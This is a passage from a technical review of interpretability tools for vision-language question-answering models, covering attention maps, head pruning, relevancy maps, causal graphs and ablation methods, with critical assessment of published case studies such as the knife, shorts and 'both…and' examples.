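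Jaunet and colleagues then checked the object detector's output to the transformer. None of the labelled boxes properly marked the knife. Next they searched for a head that connected the word "knife" with the right part of the image. The model can make this connection in any cross-modal layer, so they had to search all of them, and they found no such head. One vision-to-language head, for example, linked "knife" to various objects, mostly fruit, and no other head looked more promising.

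These two findings aren't independent, since no head can attend to a box that doesn't exist. Jaunet and colleagues also acknowledge that the missing knife doesn't explain why the model answered "yes".

They had seen similar detector errors in other instances and suspected that these were a main obstacle to correct reasoning. To test this, they trained a model with the same architecture on human-annotated objects, which gave it a correct list of what was in each image. They call this model the oracle, but this report calls it the annotated-input model. One of its heads linked the word "knife" to the knife in the image, and the model answered "no".

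A model that needs annotated input has no practical use on new photographs, because nobody has annotated them. Jaunet and colleagues therefore initialized another model with its trained weights and trained it on ordinary detector output. This transferred model also answered "no", and a head in the same layer linked "knife" to two boxes labelled "handle", both on the only knife in the picture.

| Model | Visual input | What "knife" attends to | Answer |
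|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Detected regions, none labelled "knife" | Various objects, mostly fruit | "yes" (wrong) |
| Annotated-input | Objects annotated by people | The knife | "no" |
| Transferred | Detected regions, none labelled "knife" | Two "handle" regions | "no" |

The heads in a layer have no fixed order, so the second head in one model may have the same function as the fourth in another. To make the comparison fair, Jaunet and colleagues searched all the heads in the layer each time.

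Jaunet and colleagues write that the standard model could not give a coherent answer because the knife was missing from its input. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the transferred model used the same kind of detector output and found the handles. The standard model seems not to have learned to use a handle as a substitute for a knife.

The transferred model's correct answer is also weak evidence of reasoning, because "no" is the more common answer to such questions. Its attention to the handles makes it plausible that it located the knife, but doesn't show that it compared the knife's position with the frame. A photograph with a knife at the top would be a better test, because the correct answer would be "yes", the less common one.

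A single instance can show that the detector missed an object, or whether a head put weight on a given region. It can also refute a general claim, such as that the model never answers correctly without a box for the relevant object. But it can't show how often a failure occurs, or whether the displayed attention affected the answer. Jaunet and colleagues say that hypotheses from single instances can be neither confirmed nor denied, and treat them as cues to follow up with statistics outside the tool.

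### From one photograph to the whole dataset

In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec and colleagues followed up the suspicion about the detector. They hypothesized that models learn shortcuts mainly because their visual input during training is poor. If the detector often misses objects, finds them twice or confuses one kind with another, correct reasoning frequently leads to the wrong answer, and the model can reduce its errors more easily by learning which answers are common.

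Jaunet and colleagues compared the standard small LXMERT with the annotated-input model, which received the boxes and names of all the annotated objects in an image, not only those relevant to the question. The standard model's accuracy fell sharply as the correct answers became rarer, while the annotated-input model's accuracy depended far less on rarity. On difficult questions with rare answers, they report an accuracy of about 80% for the annotated-input model and 20% for the standard one. The 20% probably refers to the very rarest answers, because the standard model correctly answers between 43% and 48% of the rare-answer questions in GQA-OOD, depending on how it was pre-trained.

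The object detector found the objects needed for rare-answer and frequent-answer questions about equally often, so detection difficulty doesn't explain why the standard model does worse on rare answers. Kervadec and colleagues measured how often the detector found these objects, counting an object as found if the detected box overlapped sufficiently with the annotated one. With a required overlap of 0.5 (the shared area divided by the total area covered by the two boxes), the detector found 77.1% of the objects for frequent-answer questions and 75.8% for rare-answer questions. The two rates were also almost equal at stricter and looser thresholds.

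It is harder to say how much of the annotated-input model's success is due to better reasoning. GQA's questions were generated from scene graphs, and the annotations in the model's input come from the same dataset. In the version used for transfer, the input also includes object attributes such as colour. To answer a question about a shirt's colour, that version only has to find the shirt in a list and read off the colour, while the standard model has to recognise the colour from a detector's description. Kervadec and colleagues concede that they have no formal proof that the annotated-input model reasons, since no dataset records what correct reasoning would look like inside a model.

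They transferred the model in four steps:

1. Train the annotated-input model on GQA.
2. Copy its weights into a new model that receives detector output. The first vision layers start from random weights, because the detector's 2,048-number descriptions are a different kind of input from object names.
3. If desired, continue with LXMERT's pre-training tasks, such as restoring hidden words.
4. Fine-tune the model on question answering with detector output.

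The results on the test questions were as follows. The last column refers to VQAv2, a dataset with questions written by people.

| Model | Rare answers | Frequent answers | GQA overall | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no pre-training | 42.9% | 49.5% | 52.4% | – |
| Transferred, no pre-training | 48.5% | 55.5% | 56.8% | – |
| Standard, with pre-training | 47.5% | 54.7% | 56.8% | 69.7% |
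| Transferred, with pre-training | 48.3% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 70.2% |

Without pre-training, the transfer clearly improved accuracy, by 5.6 points on rare answers and 6.0 points on frequent ones. These gains are about equal, so the table doesn't support Kervadec and colleagues' conclusion that the gain is particularly high on rare answers and therefore reflects reasoning rather than shortcuts.

With pre-training, the transfer raised accuracy on rare answers by only 0.8 points, or about nine of the 1,063 questions in that part of the test. In Kervadec and colleagues' results, pre-training alone raised accuracy on these answers from 42.9% to 47.5%, although they write that it doesn't help with them. Pre-training can apparently achieve much of what the transfer does.

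Kervadec and colleagues also tested more directly how much the answers depend on the visual input. The annotated-input model answered 91.5% of the questions in GQA's validation set correctly, but 58.8% when they replaced the human object labels with the detector's, without any retraining. The standard model scored 61.7% on the same set. Retraining only the vision layers of the annotated-input model on detector output brought it level with the standard model, and retraining all its layers brought it to 66.3%. The other layers evidently also had to adapt to unreliable input before the transferred model could outperform the standard one.

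### How attention varies with the type of question

In the knife case, the models differed in what one word attended to. Kervadec and colleagues also looked for differences in attention across the whole validation set. They sorted the questions by 54 functions from GQA's annotations, such as "filter color" and "verify size", and computed each head's median k-number for each function.

In the annotated-input model, attention in the language-stream heads and the vision-to-language heads varied with the question's function. For most questions that require choosing between options, some of these heads focused on a few tokens. For "choose location" and "verify weather", attention was spread widely, perhaps because the answer depends on the whole scene. Attention in most of the vision-stream and language-to-vision heads stayed close to uniform regardless of the question.

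Some heads were sharply focused for some instances and almost uniform for others. Kervadec and colleagues call these heads "bimorph". In the third vision-to-language layer, for example, questions that involved choosing a colour made attention more focused in the first, second and fourth heads and more diffuse in the third. An overall median would hide this variation, because it would make such a head look either focused or diffuse.

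The standard model had fewer of these heads, and its vision-to-language heads behaved much the same on colour-choice questions as on all the others. Kervadec and colleagues also described each function by 80 k-numbers, one for each head in the cross-modal layers, and projected them onto a plane. Similar functions formed clusters in the annotated-input model but were much more mixed in the standard model. The transferred model kept the bimorph heads and some of their dependence on the question, though in a weaker form.

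Kervadec and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the annotated-input model adapts its reasoning to the question and that the standard model largely lacks this ability. But they point out that the k-number doesn't show which objects or words a head attends to. Clean input may also sharpen attention without improving the reasoning, since it's easier to match the word "fork" with an exact object name than with an uncertain description.

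The dataset-wide analysis shows that the models' attention differs systematically, and one instance illustrates such a difference. The question is whether a fork is to the right or the left of a bowl. The detector had found the fork but labelled it "knife". In the second vision-to-language layer, the annotated-input model attended to the fork, the transferred model did so more weakly, and the standard model didn't. The fork's region was available to all three models, so a missing box can't explain the difference.

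### Wrong answers that match the attended object

In the knife and fork cases, the standard model's maps lack an expected connection. In other cases, a map shows a connection that seems to explain the wrong answer. The transferred model answered "remote-control" when asked "What is the woman holding?" about a picture of a woman with a hair dryer. The frequency of that answer doesn't explain the error well, since "remote-control" isn't among the ten most common answers to the question, according to Jaunet and colleagues.

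The detector had again missed the decisive object, the remote control. In most of the vision-to-language heads, the strongest connection was between the word "holding" and boxes labelled "hand", a sensible place to look for a held object. Other boxes were labelled "television" and "knob", which are at least thematically close to a remote control. One head of the vision stream and some early vision-to-language heads also associated these boxes with the woman or with the word "holding".

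When Jaunet and colleagues flattened the attention of these heads and ran the model again, the answer changed to "cell phone", which is a more frequent answer and also wrong. They take this as confirmation that the heads had pushed the model towards "remote-control". The change shows that the heads influenced the answer, but not that the television box was responsible, because flattening a head removes all its connections, including any that involve the hands.

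Aflalo and colleagues report two colour errors that are easier to interpret, both from WebQA, a benchmark in which a model must first select relevant articles or images and then write a full answer. They viewed the image heatmaps of head 5 in layer 11 of KD-VLP. When the model correctly answered that the centre of a flower was yellow, the heatmap covered the centre.

In one error, the model was asked about the colour of a piece of clothing. The correct object was a maroon dress, but the heatmap concentrated on white feathers, and the model answered "white". In the other, the question was about the olives in a tagine. The heatmap missed the olives and highlighted a yellow vegetable, and the model answered "yellow".

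In both cases, the model named the colour of the object that the head attended to. This match makes the heatmaps more convincing than a display that shows only that the right connection is missing. But Aflalo and colleagues chose one head out of many and didn't test whether the answer depended on it. "White" is also a common answer to questions about colour, so the model might have given it without the feathers. A common answer is less likely to explain the yellow vegetable, but two examples can't show that the head usually reveals which object the model has confused with another.

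### Relevancy maps in LVLM-Interpret

With LVLM-Interpret's relevancy maps, the user can see which parts of the input contributed to a generated word without choosing a head. The tool arranges the scores of the image patches in a grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and displays it as a heatmap.

The method comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. It starts with the attention maps of one layer. Let $A_h$ be the map of head *h*, *H* the number of heads in the layer and *y* the model's score for the answer in question. The gradient $\nabla A_h$ contains, for each cell of the map, the rate at which *y* would change if that attention weight changed slightly. The method multiplies each weight by its gradient, replaces negative products with zero and averages over the heads:

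$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A_h \odot A_h\big)^{+}$$

A matrix *R* then keeps track of how relevant each token is to every other token. At the start, each token is relevant only to itself, so *R* is the identity matrix. From the first layer to the last, the method updates it by

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

The product $\bar A R$ accounts for indirect routes. Suppose that in the first layer, $\bar A$ is 0.5 for the contribution of an image patch to a word in the question. In the second layer, it is 0.4 for the word's contribution to the final token and 0.1 for the patch's. All other values are zero. After the second layer, the relevance of the patch to the final token is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. The second layer's value alone, 0.1, leaves out the information that had already passed from the patch into the word.

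This rule is sufficient for single-stream models. For LXMERT, the method needs separate matrices for relations among words, among regions and between the two streams. When words (*t*) receive information from image regions (*i*), it uses

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar R^{tt})^{\top} \bar A\, \bar R^{ii}$$

where the bars over *R* indicate that the method has rescaled the relations accumulated within each stream. This step is needed because a region's vector already contains information from other regions by the time a word attends to it, and the words have mixed with one another too. The row of $R^{ti}$ that belongs to the CLS token then gives the relevance of each region to the answer.

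Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on LXMERT with 10,000 random question-image pairs. They removed words or image regions step by step and measured accuracy along the way. With a good relevancy map, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy during the removal.

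| What was removed, and in which order | Relevancy map | Raw attention in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Regions, most relevant first (lower is better) | 51.1 | 54.2 |
| Regions, least relevant first (higher is better) | 63.2 | 61.3 |
| Words, most relevant first (lower is better) | 21.6 | 32.6 |
| Words, least relevant first (higher is better) | 48.7 | 38.3 |

The relevancy maps are far better than raw attention for words, but only two or three points better for image regions. The advantage for regions may be small partly because LXMERT can often produce a reasonable answer from the question alone, so removing regions does limited damage in any order.

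Because the method sets negative values to zero and then averages over heads, the user can't tell from a relevancy map which head was responsible for the answer, or whether another head made a negative contribution. Suppose two heads both put a weight of 0.6 on a patch, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.5. The products are 0.3 and −0.3. The method sets the negative one to zero, so the average is 0.15. Two heads that each contribute 0.15 give the same result. LVLM-Interpret still displays the raw attention of individual heads, but without the gradients that connect it with the answer.

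### The garbage truck and the shirt

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues used relevancy maps to study LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMVP, a benchmark of fairly simple questions about images that are known to be difficult for LVLMs. They calculated relevance back through the language model's layers to the image and text features it receives.

In one case, LLaVA said a garbage truck's door was open or closed depending on how the question was worded, and relevancy scores were higher for the text than for the image. In the other, LLaVA correctly answered "yellow" to "What color is the man's shirt?" and gave the same answer when the question was rephrased. When Ben Melech Stan and colleagues recoloured the shirt purple or green in the image, the answer changed to match. Here relevancy scores were higher for the image than for the text.

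They conclude that LLaVA is easier to manipulate when it relies mainly on the text. The two cases fit this explanation, but a difference between the questions could also produce the scores by itself. If a question already mentions an open door, the model can copy "open" into its reply, and the text will be highly relevant to that word even if the model has also used the image. A question about the colour of a shirt doesn't supply the word "yellow", so the model has to get it from the image or guess. For the door question, the relevance scores for "yes" would be more informative, because that word gives the model's answer.

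The replies are stronger evidence than the relevancy maps. If two statements about the same door contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and a reply that changes with the colour of the shirt must depend on the image. The maps also suggest which parts of the input were involved.

### Causal graphs from the last layer

LVLM-Interpret can also propose a small set of image patches without which the model would have generated a different word. It does this with CLEANN, a method from *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023). Before LVLM-Interpret, researchers had applied CLEANN to one kind of input at a time, for example in recommendation systems and sentiment analysis.

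CLEANN takes an attention map *A* from the last layer and calculates how similar the rows of any two tokens are:

$$C = A A^{\top}, \qquad \rho_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sqrt{C_{ii}\,C_{jj}}}$$

The value of $\rho_{ij}$ is 1 if tokens *i* and *j* distribute their attention in the same way, and 0 if they attend to entirely different tokens. CLEANN treats it as a correlation and checks whether it remains when other tokens are held constant. For tokens *a* and *b* and a third token *c*, the partial correlation is

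$$\rho_{ab\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{ab} - \rho_{ac}\,\rho_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ac}^2)(1-\rho_{bc}^2)}}$$

Suppose the generated word "yellow" has a correlation of 0.48 with one patch and 0.8 with a second patch, and the two patches have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The partial correlation between "yellow" and the first patch, given the second, is zero, because 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. CLEANN therefore treats the first patch as related to "yellow" only through the second and draws no direct connection between them. Raw attention weights can't show this difference, because each one describes a pair of tokens in isolation.

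For the shirt question, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues took the 50 image tokens that "yellow" attended to most in head 24 and made each a node in a graph. The algorithm then used tests of this kind to decide which nodes to connect and, where possible, in which direction. A double-headed arrow stands for a hidden common cause, and a small circle at the end of a line means the direction is undetermined. From this graph, the tool extracts a tree with "yellow" at its root. It searches for an explanation among the nearest patches first, then moves outwards, and the user can enlarge or reduce the set of patches.

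Unlike the relevancy maps, such a graph can show a single head. But it uses only the last layer, so it leaves out what the words absorbed from the image in earlier layers. This is a serious limitation for LLaVA-1.5-7B, since Yang and colleagues found that the model's attention drifts away from the relevant regions as it nears the last layers. The initial selection of 50 tokens also excludes any patch that received little attention from the word, even if the patch's information reached the word by another route.

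Ben Melech Stan and colleagues suggest that large models of this kind may implicitly learn to represent causal structure. The shirt example gives little support for this. The explanation is defined as the patches whose removal would make LLaVA name another colour. The example marks these patches at several search distances but doesn't include the colour LLaVA names once they are hidden.

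## Switching heads off and changing the question

Attention maps, relevancy maps and causal graphs describe a single run of the model. To find out whether a head or a word affected the answer, the user has to change it and run the model again. In VisQA, the user can flatten the attention of chosen heads (Jaunet and colleagues call this pruning) or type a new question about the image. LVLM-Interpret lets the user edit the image as well.

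### What pruning does to an attention map

In VisQA, Jaunet and colleagues prune a head by replacing its attention map with a uniform one, in which all tokens in a row have the same weight. The head stays in the model, whereas pruning usually means removing part of a network. The user clicks the heads to prune, or selects all heads in one k-number band, and then presses "ask" to run the model again.

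If a row has *N* tokens, each weight becomes 1/*N*, and the head passes on the plain average of the values:

$$z_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} W_V x_j$$

Every receiving token *i* gets the same result. A pruned vision-to-language head sends "knife", "top" and the question mark the same average of all 36 regions, so it can no longer select a region, but it still supplies some information about the image.

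Researchers who study text-only models more often replace the head's output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) uses a method closer to VisQA's, which replaces a head's attention map with its average over a collection of texts and leaves the values unchanged.

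Suppose an image has four regions and the values are single numbers: 8 for a knife, 0 for an apple, and 2 each for a table and a bowl. The word "knife" gives these regions weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the head passes on 5.6 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 6. In a second image, an orange with a value of 0 takes the place of the knife, and the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which gives 1.6. If these two images are the whole dataset, the interventions have the following effects:

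| Intervention | Output, image with a knife | Output, image without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Uniform attention map (VisQA's pruning) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Average attention map | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Average output (mean ablation) | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Zero output (zero ablation) | 0 | 0 |

Zero and mean ablation make the two outputs identical, so the head passes on no information about the image. With pruning, the outputs still differ because the average of the regions depends on what they contain.

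*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which covers text-only models, splits a head's output into its average and the deviation for the current input. In the example, the average is 3.8 and the deviations are +2.2 and −2.2. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both parts. If later layers rely on a constant contribution of about 3.8, zeroing the head can change the answer even though the model never used the head's information about the image.

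*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) points out a further problem with zeroing, in the text-only model GPT-2. The model never encountered a zero output in training, so its answer may change simply because the next layer receives unusual input. Uniform attention is less unusual for the many heads that already spread their attention widely, but it may be just as unusual for a head that always focuses on one or two tokens.

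Huang also found an error in an existing implementation of zero ablation. The program zeroed part of the layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together, so it removed a bit of every head instead of one whole head. The effects it measured had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of the correct method, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. VisQA's pruning, as Jaunet and colleagues describe it, avoids this error because it changes the attention map, which the head uses before the layer mixes the heads.

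Pruning hardly changes a head whose attention is already almost uniform, so it can't show how much the model depends on the average that head supplies. When Kervadec and colleagues pruned the vision stream's heads in the annotated-input model, accuracy on GQA's validation set fell only from 91.5% to 91.4%. The model evidently doesn't need these heads to attend selectively, but it might still need their output.

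### The person wearing shorts

The transferred model correctly answers "Is the person wearing shorts?" with "yes", a rare answer to this kind of question. In the first language-to-vision layer, one head links "shorts" with the region labelled "shorts", and "person" with regions labelled "woman", "shirt", "shoe" and "leg". The experts who tried VisQA concluded that the model had found the right objects. One expected that without such links the model could hardly recover and might use a shortcut.

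Jaunet and colleagues tested this by pruning all four heads in the layer. The question has eight tokens if every word stays whole, so each region's attention weight on "shorts" became 1/8, whether or not the region showed shorts. Attention in the following vision-to-language layers became more diffuse, in some cases almost uniform, and the answer changed to "no", the most frequent answer.

The expert predicted this result, and it shows that the layer affected the answer. But the question has only two sensible answers, so any disturbance strong enough to overturn "yes" would probably have produced "no", which is also the shortcut answer. The model may have lost information about the shorts and fallen back on the common answer, but more general damage would explain the result equally well. An open question can reveal more, as in the hair-dryer case, where pruning replaced one wrong object with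 another.

The user could narrow this down by asking the same question about people in long trousers. A model that falls back on the frequent answer should keep answering "no" after pruning, whereas general damage might change some of these answers to "yes". Pruning the four heads of a different layer would show whether the effect is specific to this layer.

It would also help to know how far the scores moved. VisQA's list of answers shows the user whether "yes" lost narrowly or by a wide margin, but Jaunet and colleagues report only that the answer changed. Huang recommends a continuous measure because an ablation can lower a model's confidence considerably without changing its top answer.

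Results for the whole dataset suggest that language-to-vision heads matter for many questions. Kervadec and colleagues report that pruning these heads in the annotated-input model reduced accuracy from 91.5% to 68.1%, a loss of about a quarter of its correct answers. They nevertheless describe the model as resilient to this intervention.

### "Both" and "and"

The most ambitious use of pruning in VisQA began with the question "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?" The transferred model answered "yes", the most frequent answer, although the picture contained no knife and the object detector had not found one. The model correctly answered "no" when asked only about knives, and again when Jaunet and colleagues swapped "knives" and "pizzas" in the original question. They inferred that the model ignores the first noun in questions with "and", which is consistent with all three answers.

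Jaunet and colleagues then used the head filter to see how much attention each word received. The word "and" received little or none in the language self-attention heads. The word "both" received concentrated attention in 19 of the small model's 56 word-to-word heads, about a third, spread over most of the language layers and some of the cross-modal layers. After they pruned these 19 heads, the model answered "no" whatever the order of the nouns.

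They repeated the test on the 34 questions in the evaluation data that contained the word "and". The counts in the table are approximate because they were converted from the reported percentages.

| | Original order | Words around "and" swapped |
|---|---|---|
| All heads intact | 62% (21 of 34) | 64% (22 of 34) |
| 19 heads pruned | 76% (26 of 34) | 74% (25 of 34) |

Jaunet and colleagues credit the pruning with an improvement of 10% in the worst case. This is three questions, and the larger gain is five. The percentages give only the net result, but the strength of the evidence for a five-question gain also depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If improvements and deteriorations were equally likely, the chance of correcting five answers and spoiling none among five changes would be 1/32, or 3%. But if pruning corrected eight answers and spoiled three, the chance of at least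 eight improvements among eleven changes would be 11%. For the swapped questions, even the best case of three improvements out of three has a chance of 1/8.

Jaunet and colleagues also chose the heads after seeing the failure. They selected the heads by their attention to "both", not by their effect on accuracy, so the test isn't entirely circular. Still, if the question about knives and pizzas is one of the 34, it accounts for one of the five corrected answers. Huang avoided this problem by choosing heads on one half of the examples and measuring their effect on the other half.

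The biggest gap is that Jaunet and colleagues report no comparison with a random set of 19 heads, let alone one with the same number of heads in each layer. Flattening any third of the language heads might make the model answer "no" more often. This would correct the answers to questions like the one about knives and pizzas and spoil the answers to questions for which "yes" is right. If it corrected more answers than it spoiled, accuracy would rise even though the model handled "and" no better.

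Kervadec and colleagues came closest to such a control when they pruned randomly chosen heads in the cross-modal layers. In the annotated-input model, accuracy on questions with the "and" function dropped steeply after they pruned relatively few heads, while accuracy on questions that involve choosing between options held up until they pruned many. In the standard model, the damage seemed unrelated to the function. Random pruning at least doesn't look like an easy way to improve a model. However, Jaunet and colleagues pruned a different model, and many of their 19 heads are in the language stream, where Kervadec and colleagues did no random pruning.

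Even if the gain is real, attention to "both" may not have been the problem. The question has 12 tokens, so in a pruned head each receives 1/12, or 8%, of the attention. The share of "both" falls, but the shares of "and" and other words that had received little attention rise, and either change could have helped. Jaunet and colleagues selected the 34 questions by the word "and", so some may not contain "both". A simpler test is to leave the heads unchanged and delete "both", so that the question becomes "Are there knives and pizzas in this image?" If the model answers this correctly, "both" probably caused the error.

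### Asking a second question

Changing the question tests the model without putting its heads into an artificial state. In one example by Jaunet and colleagues, the model correctly answered "mirror" to the GQA question "Is this a mirror or a sofa?" When they typed "Is there a mirror in this image?", it answered "no". They suspect that the first answer came from a shortcut, because "mirror" is the correct answer to that GQA question in 85% of cases.

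The two answers contradict each other, so the model can't have based both on reliable recognition of the mirror. It is less clear which answer came from a shortcut. The model may have answered "mirror" because it is common, or it may have detected the mirror and then answered "no" because of some regularity in questions that begin with "is there". The first question is also easier because it only requires the image to match "mirror" better than "sofa", while the second requires the evidence for a mirror to be strong enough for a "yes".

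More questions would help separate these explanations. If the model also answers "no" when asked whether there is a sofa, it probably tends to answer "no" to questions about existence. The most direct test of the suspected shortcut would be to ask "Is this a mirror or a sofa?" about a picture of a sofa, since a model that relies on frequency would still answer "mirror".

GQA has no annotated answers for questions that users type, so users have to judge the model's answers themselves. Jaunet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on GQA's templated questions, so an error may be due to unfamiliar phrasing in a typed question. A pair of questions can reveal a contradiction but doesn't link it to a particular head.

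### Subtracting two attention maps

Subtracting attention maps shows what a change of wording does inside the model. In the train example by Jaunet and colleagues, one language-to-vision head seemed to match colour words with regions of that colour. The next table shows the subtraction for the region with the blue train, using invented weights.

| | CLS | is | the | train | blue / red | ? | SEP |
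|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the train blue?" (saved) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Is the train red?" (new) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Difference | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.15 | −0.55 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Both rows sum to 1, so when the colour word loses 0.55, the other tokens must gain 0.55 between them. The increase for "train" may therefore be only a side effect rather than a sign that the word became more important.

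One extra word makes the subtraction useless because it moves every later word over by one column. Suppose the new question is "Is the big train blue?" and the region gives "train" a weight of 0.10 and "blue" 0.60. These words are now in the fifth and sixth columns, where the saved question has "blue" with 0.65 and the question mark with 0.05. The tool would show differences of −0.55 and +0.55, although attention to "blue" fell by only 0.05. Replacing "blue" with a rare colour word can cause the same problem, because the tokenizer may split it into two pieces. The rows have to match too, so the subtraction also fails with a different photograph, whose third region is some other object.

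During a comparison, the overview shows differences in k-numbers, so it reveals only heads whose spread of attention changed. A head whose attention moves from one word to another may look unchanged.

The train example also doesn't show that this head matches colours. The head is in the second cross-modal layer, so the regions had already received information from the question in the first layer, and an earlier head may have done the matching. To find out whether the head matters for the answer, the user could prune it and ask both questions again. Comparing ordinary and pruned runs of the same question would also avoid the alignment problem, because every token stays in place.

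### Editing the image

Changing the image while keeping the question fixed tests whether the answer depends on what the image shows. LVLM-Interpret has a basic image-editing function next to its chat window, and Ben Melech Stan and colleagues suggest using it to probe the model with adversarial variations of an image. Their recoloured shirt is a good example of a controlled edit because it changed the correct answer by changing only the colour.

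In the garbage truck example, only the question's wording changed. LLaVA's contradictory replies therefore don't show that it ignored the door completely. One could test that by editing the picture to turn an open door into a closed one and asking both versions of the question again.

Removing an object is harder to interpret than recolouring it. If the user paints over the shirt, the model may change its answer because the colour information is gone or because the picture now contains an odd blank area. Zero ablation of a head is hard to interpret for the same reason. Small edits can also have wide effects because the vision encoder mixes information between patches before passing it to the language model.

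In a detector-based model such as LXMERT, the detector may return different boxes or list them in a different order after an image edit, so that the rows of the attention maps no longer correspond. LLaVA divides the image into a regular grid, which makes it easier to compare the attention on one patch before and after the edit.

### Live models and saved examples

All these tests require running the model again while the user waits. For VisQA, Jaunet and colleagues aimed for new answers in less than a couple of seconds, because an expert may need to make many queries. The knives and pizzas case took at least five runs on one picture: the original question, the one about knives alone, the swapped version, and both orders with the 19 heads pruned. Five runs take ten seconds at two seconds each, but five minutes at a minute each. Pruning the small model's 136 heads one at a time would take about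 four and a half minutes at the faster speed and more than two hours at the slower one.

VisQA's interface runs in a web browser and sends each request to a server, which runs the model on the question and image and returns the results. The original version of VL-InterpreT, by Aflalo and colleagues, only loads its 100 saved examples, so the user can open one without running the model. It can also search all the saved examples at once. In layer 11, for instance, the image patch with the vector most similar to that of the word "plants" came from a different photograph and also showed plants.

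Saved examples can't show how a model would respond to a new question. Storing the results of every possible pruning isn't feasible either, since 136 heads can be switched on or off in 2¹³⁶ combinations, or about 9 × 10⁴⁰, for each instance. Aflalo and colleagues later added a live model to VL-InterpreT, so users can change the text or image and see the effect on attention and hidden states.

LVLM-Interpret also runs its model live, but a language model takes longer to respond because it generates its reply one token at a time. Every rephrased question or edited image requires a new reply. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues don't describe a way to switch off a head, so a user who suspects a particular head has to test it outside the tool.

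## Measuring which heads matter for the answer

VisQA's colours show how focused a head is, but Jaunet and colleagues concede that the display makes it difficult to judge how much the head influences the output. The experts who tried the tool proposed drawing influential heads larger. They suggested measuring influence by the gradient of the model's output with respect to a statistic of the head, such as its k-number.

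A gradient measures the effect of a slight change, and the k-number is unsuitable for gradients because it is based on a count of tokens. Most small changes to the attention weights do not change the count. Many different attention maps also have the same k-number, so a change in it has no single effect on the output. The experts' idea becomes workable if the gradient is taken with respect to something the model computes with, such as the head's output.

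### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers working on text-only models argued over whether attention weights explain a prediction at all. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models in which an attention layer weighs the words of a text. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. They could also construct very different weights for the same text that barely changed the prediction.

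Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that finding alternative weights for one text at a time proves little, because a trained model has to produce its weights for all texts with the same parameters. When they trained whole models to use different attention, the new weights did worse than the original ones in a simple diagnostic test. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation.

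Neither paper settles the matter for a VQA transformer, in which hundreds of heads in many layers contribute to one answer.

### Gradient scores and pruning in text-only models

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) gave the standard gradient score in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They multiply the output $z_h$ of each head by a number $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 if the head is removed. The importance of the head is the average size of the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to this number:

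$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,z_h(x)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial z_h(x)}\right|$$

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the correct answer, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over a dataset. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the heads on an input, whereas removing heads one at a time takes a separate run for each.

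A tool for single instances would have to adapt the formula by leaving out the average and keeping the sign, so that the user can tell heads that support the answer from heads that oppose it. It would also have to replace the loss with the model's score for its own answer, because a question a user types has no annotated answer.

The gradient describes only small changes, which can be misleading when the model is confident. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", the score for "yes" is 8 points above the score for "no", and one head contributes 6 of these points. The probability of "yes" is then 99.97%. The loss (the negative logarithm of this probability) is almost flat here, so the head's gradient is only 0.002. Removing the head reduces the lead to 2 points and the probability to 88%. The loss rises by 0.127, about sixty times the change estimated from the gradient. The gradient of the lead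 would be 6, equal to the head's contribution. A display should therefore use the scores before the softmax, especially for answers like the one to the knife question, which the model gave with more than 95% confidence.

Michel and colleagues used their score to decide which heads to remove first. They could remove about 20% of a translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss in performance. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained a translation model with a gate on each head and a penalty for every open gate. They removed 38 of the encoder's 48 heads, which lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by 0.15 points. The heads that remained longest mostly had recognisable functions, such as attending to neighbouring words, syntactic relations or rare words.

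Voita and colleagues let the remaining heads adapt during training, so their result shows only that a model can learn to do without most of its heads. The finished model may have been using those heads before they were removed.

### Head attribution

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) began by switching off one head at a time in ten such models. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph in one word, using 200 photographs whose main object the model had already named correctly. To switch off a head, they replaced its keys and values for the image tokens with averages, so the head could no longer pass on anything specific to the picture.

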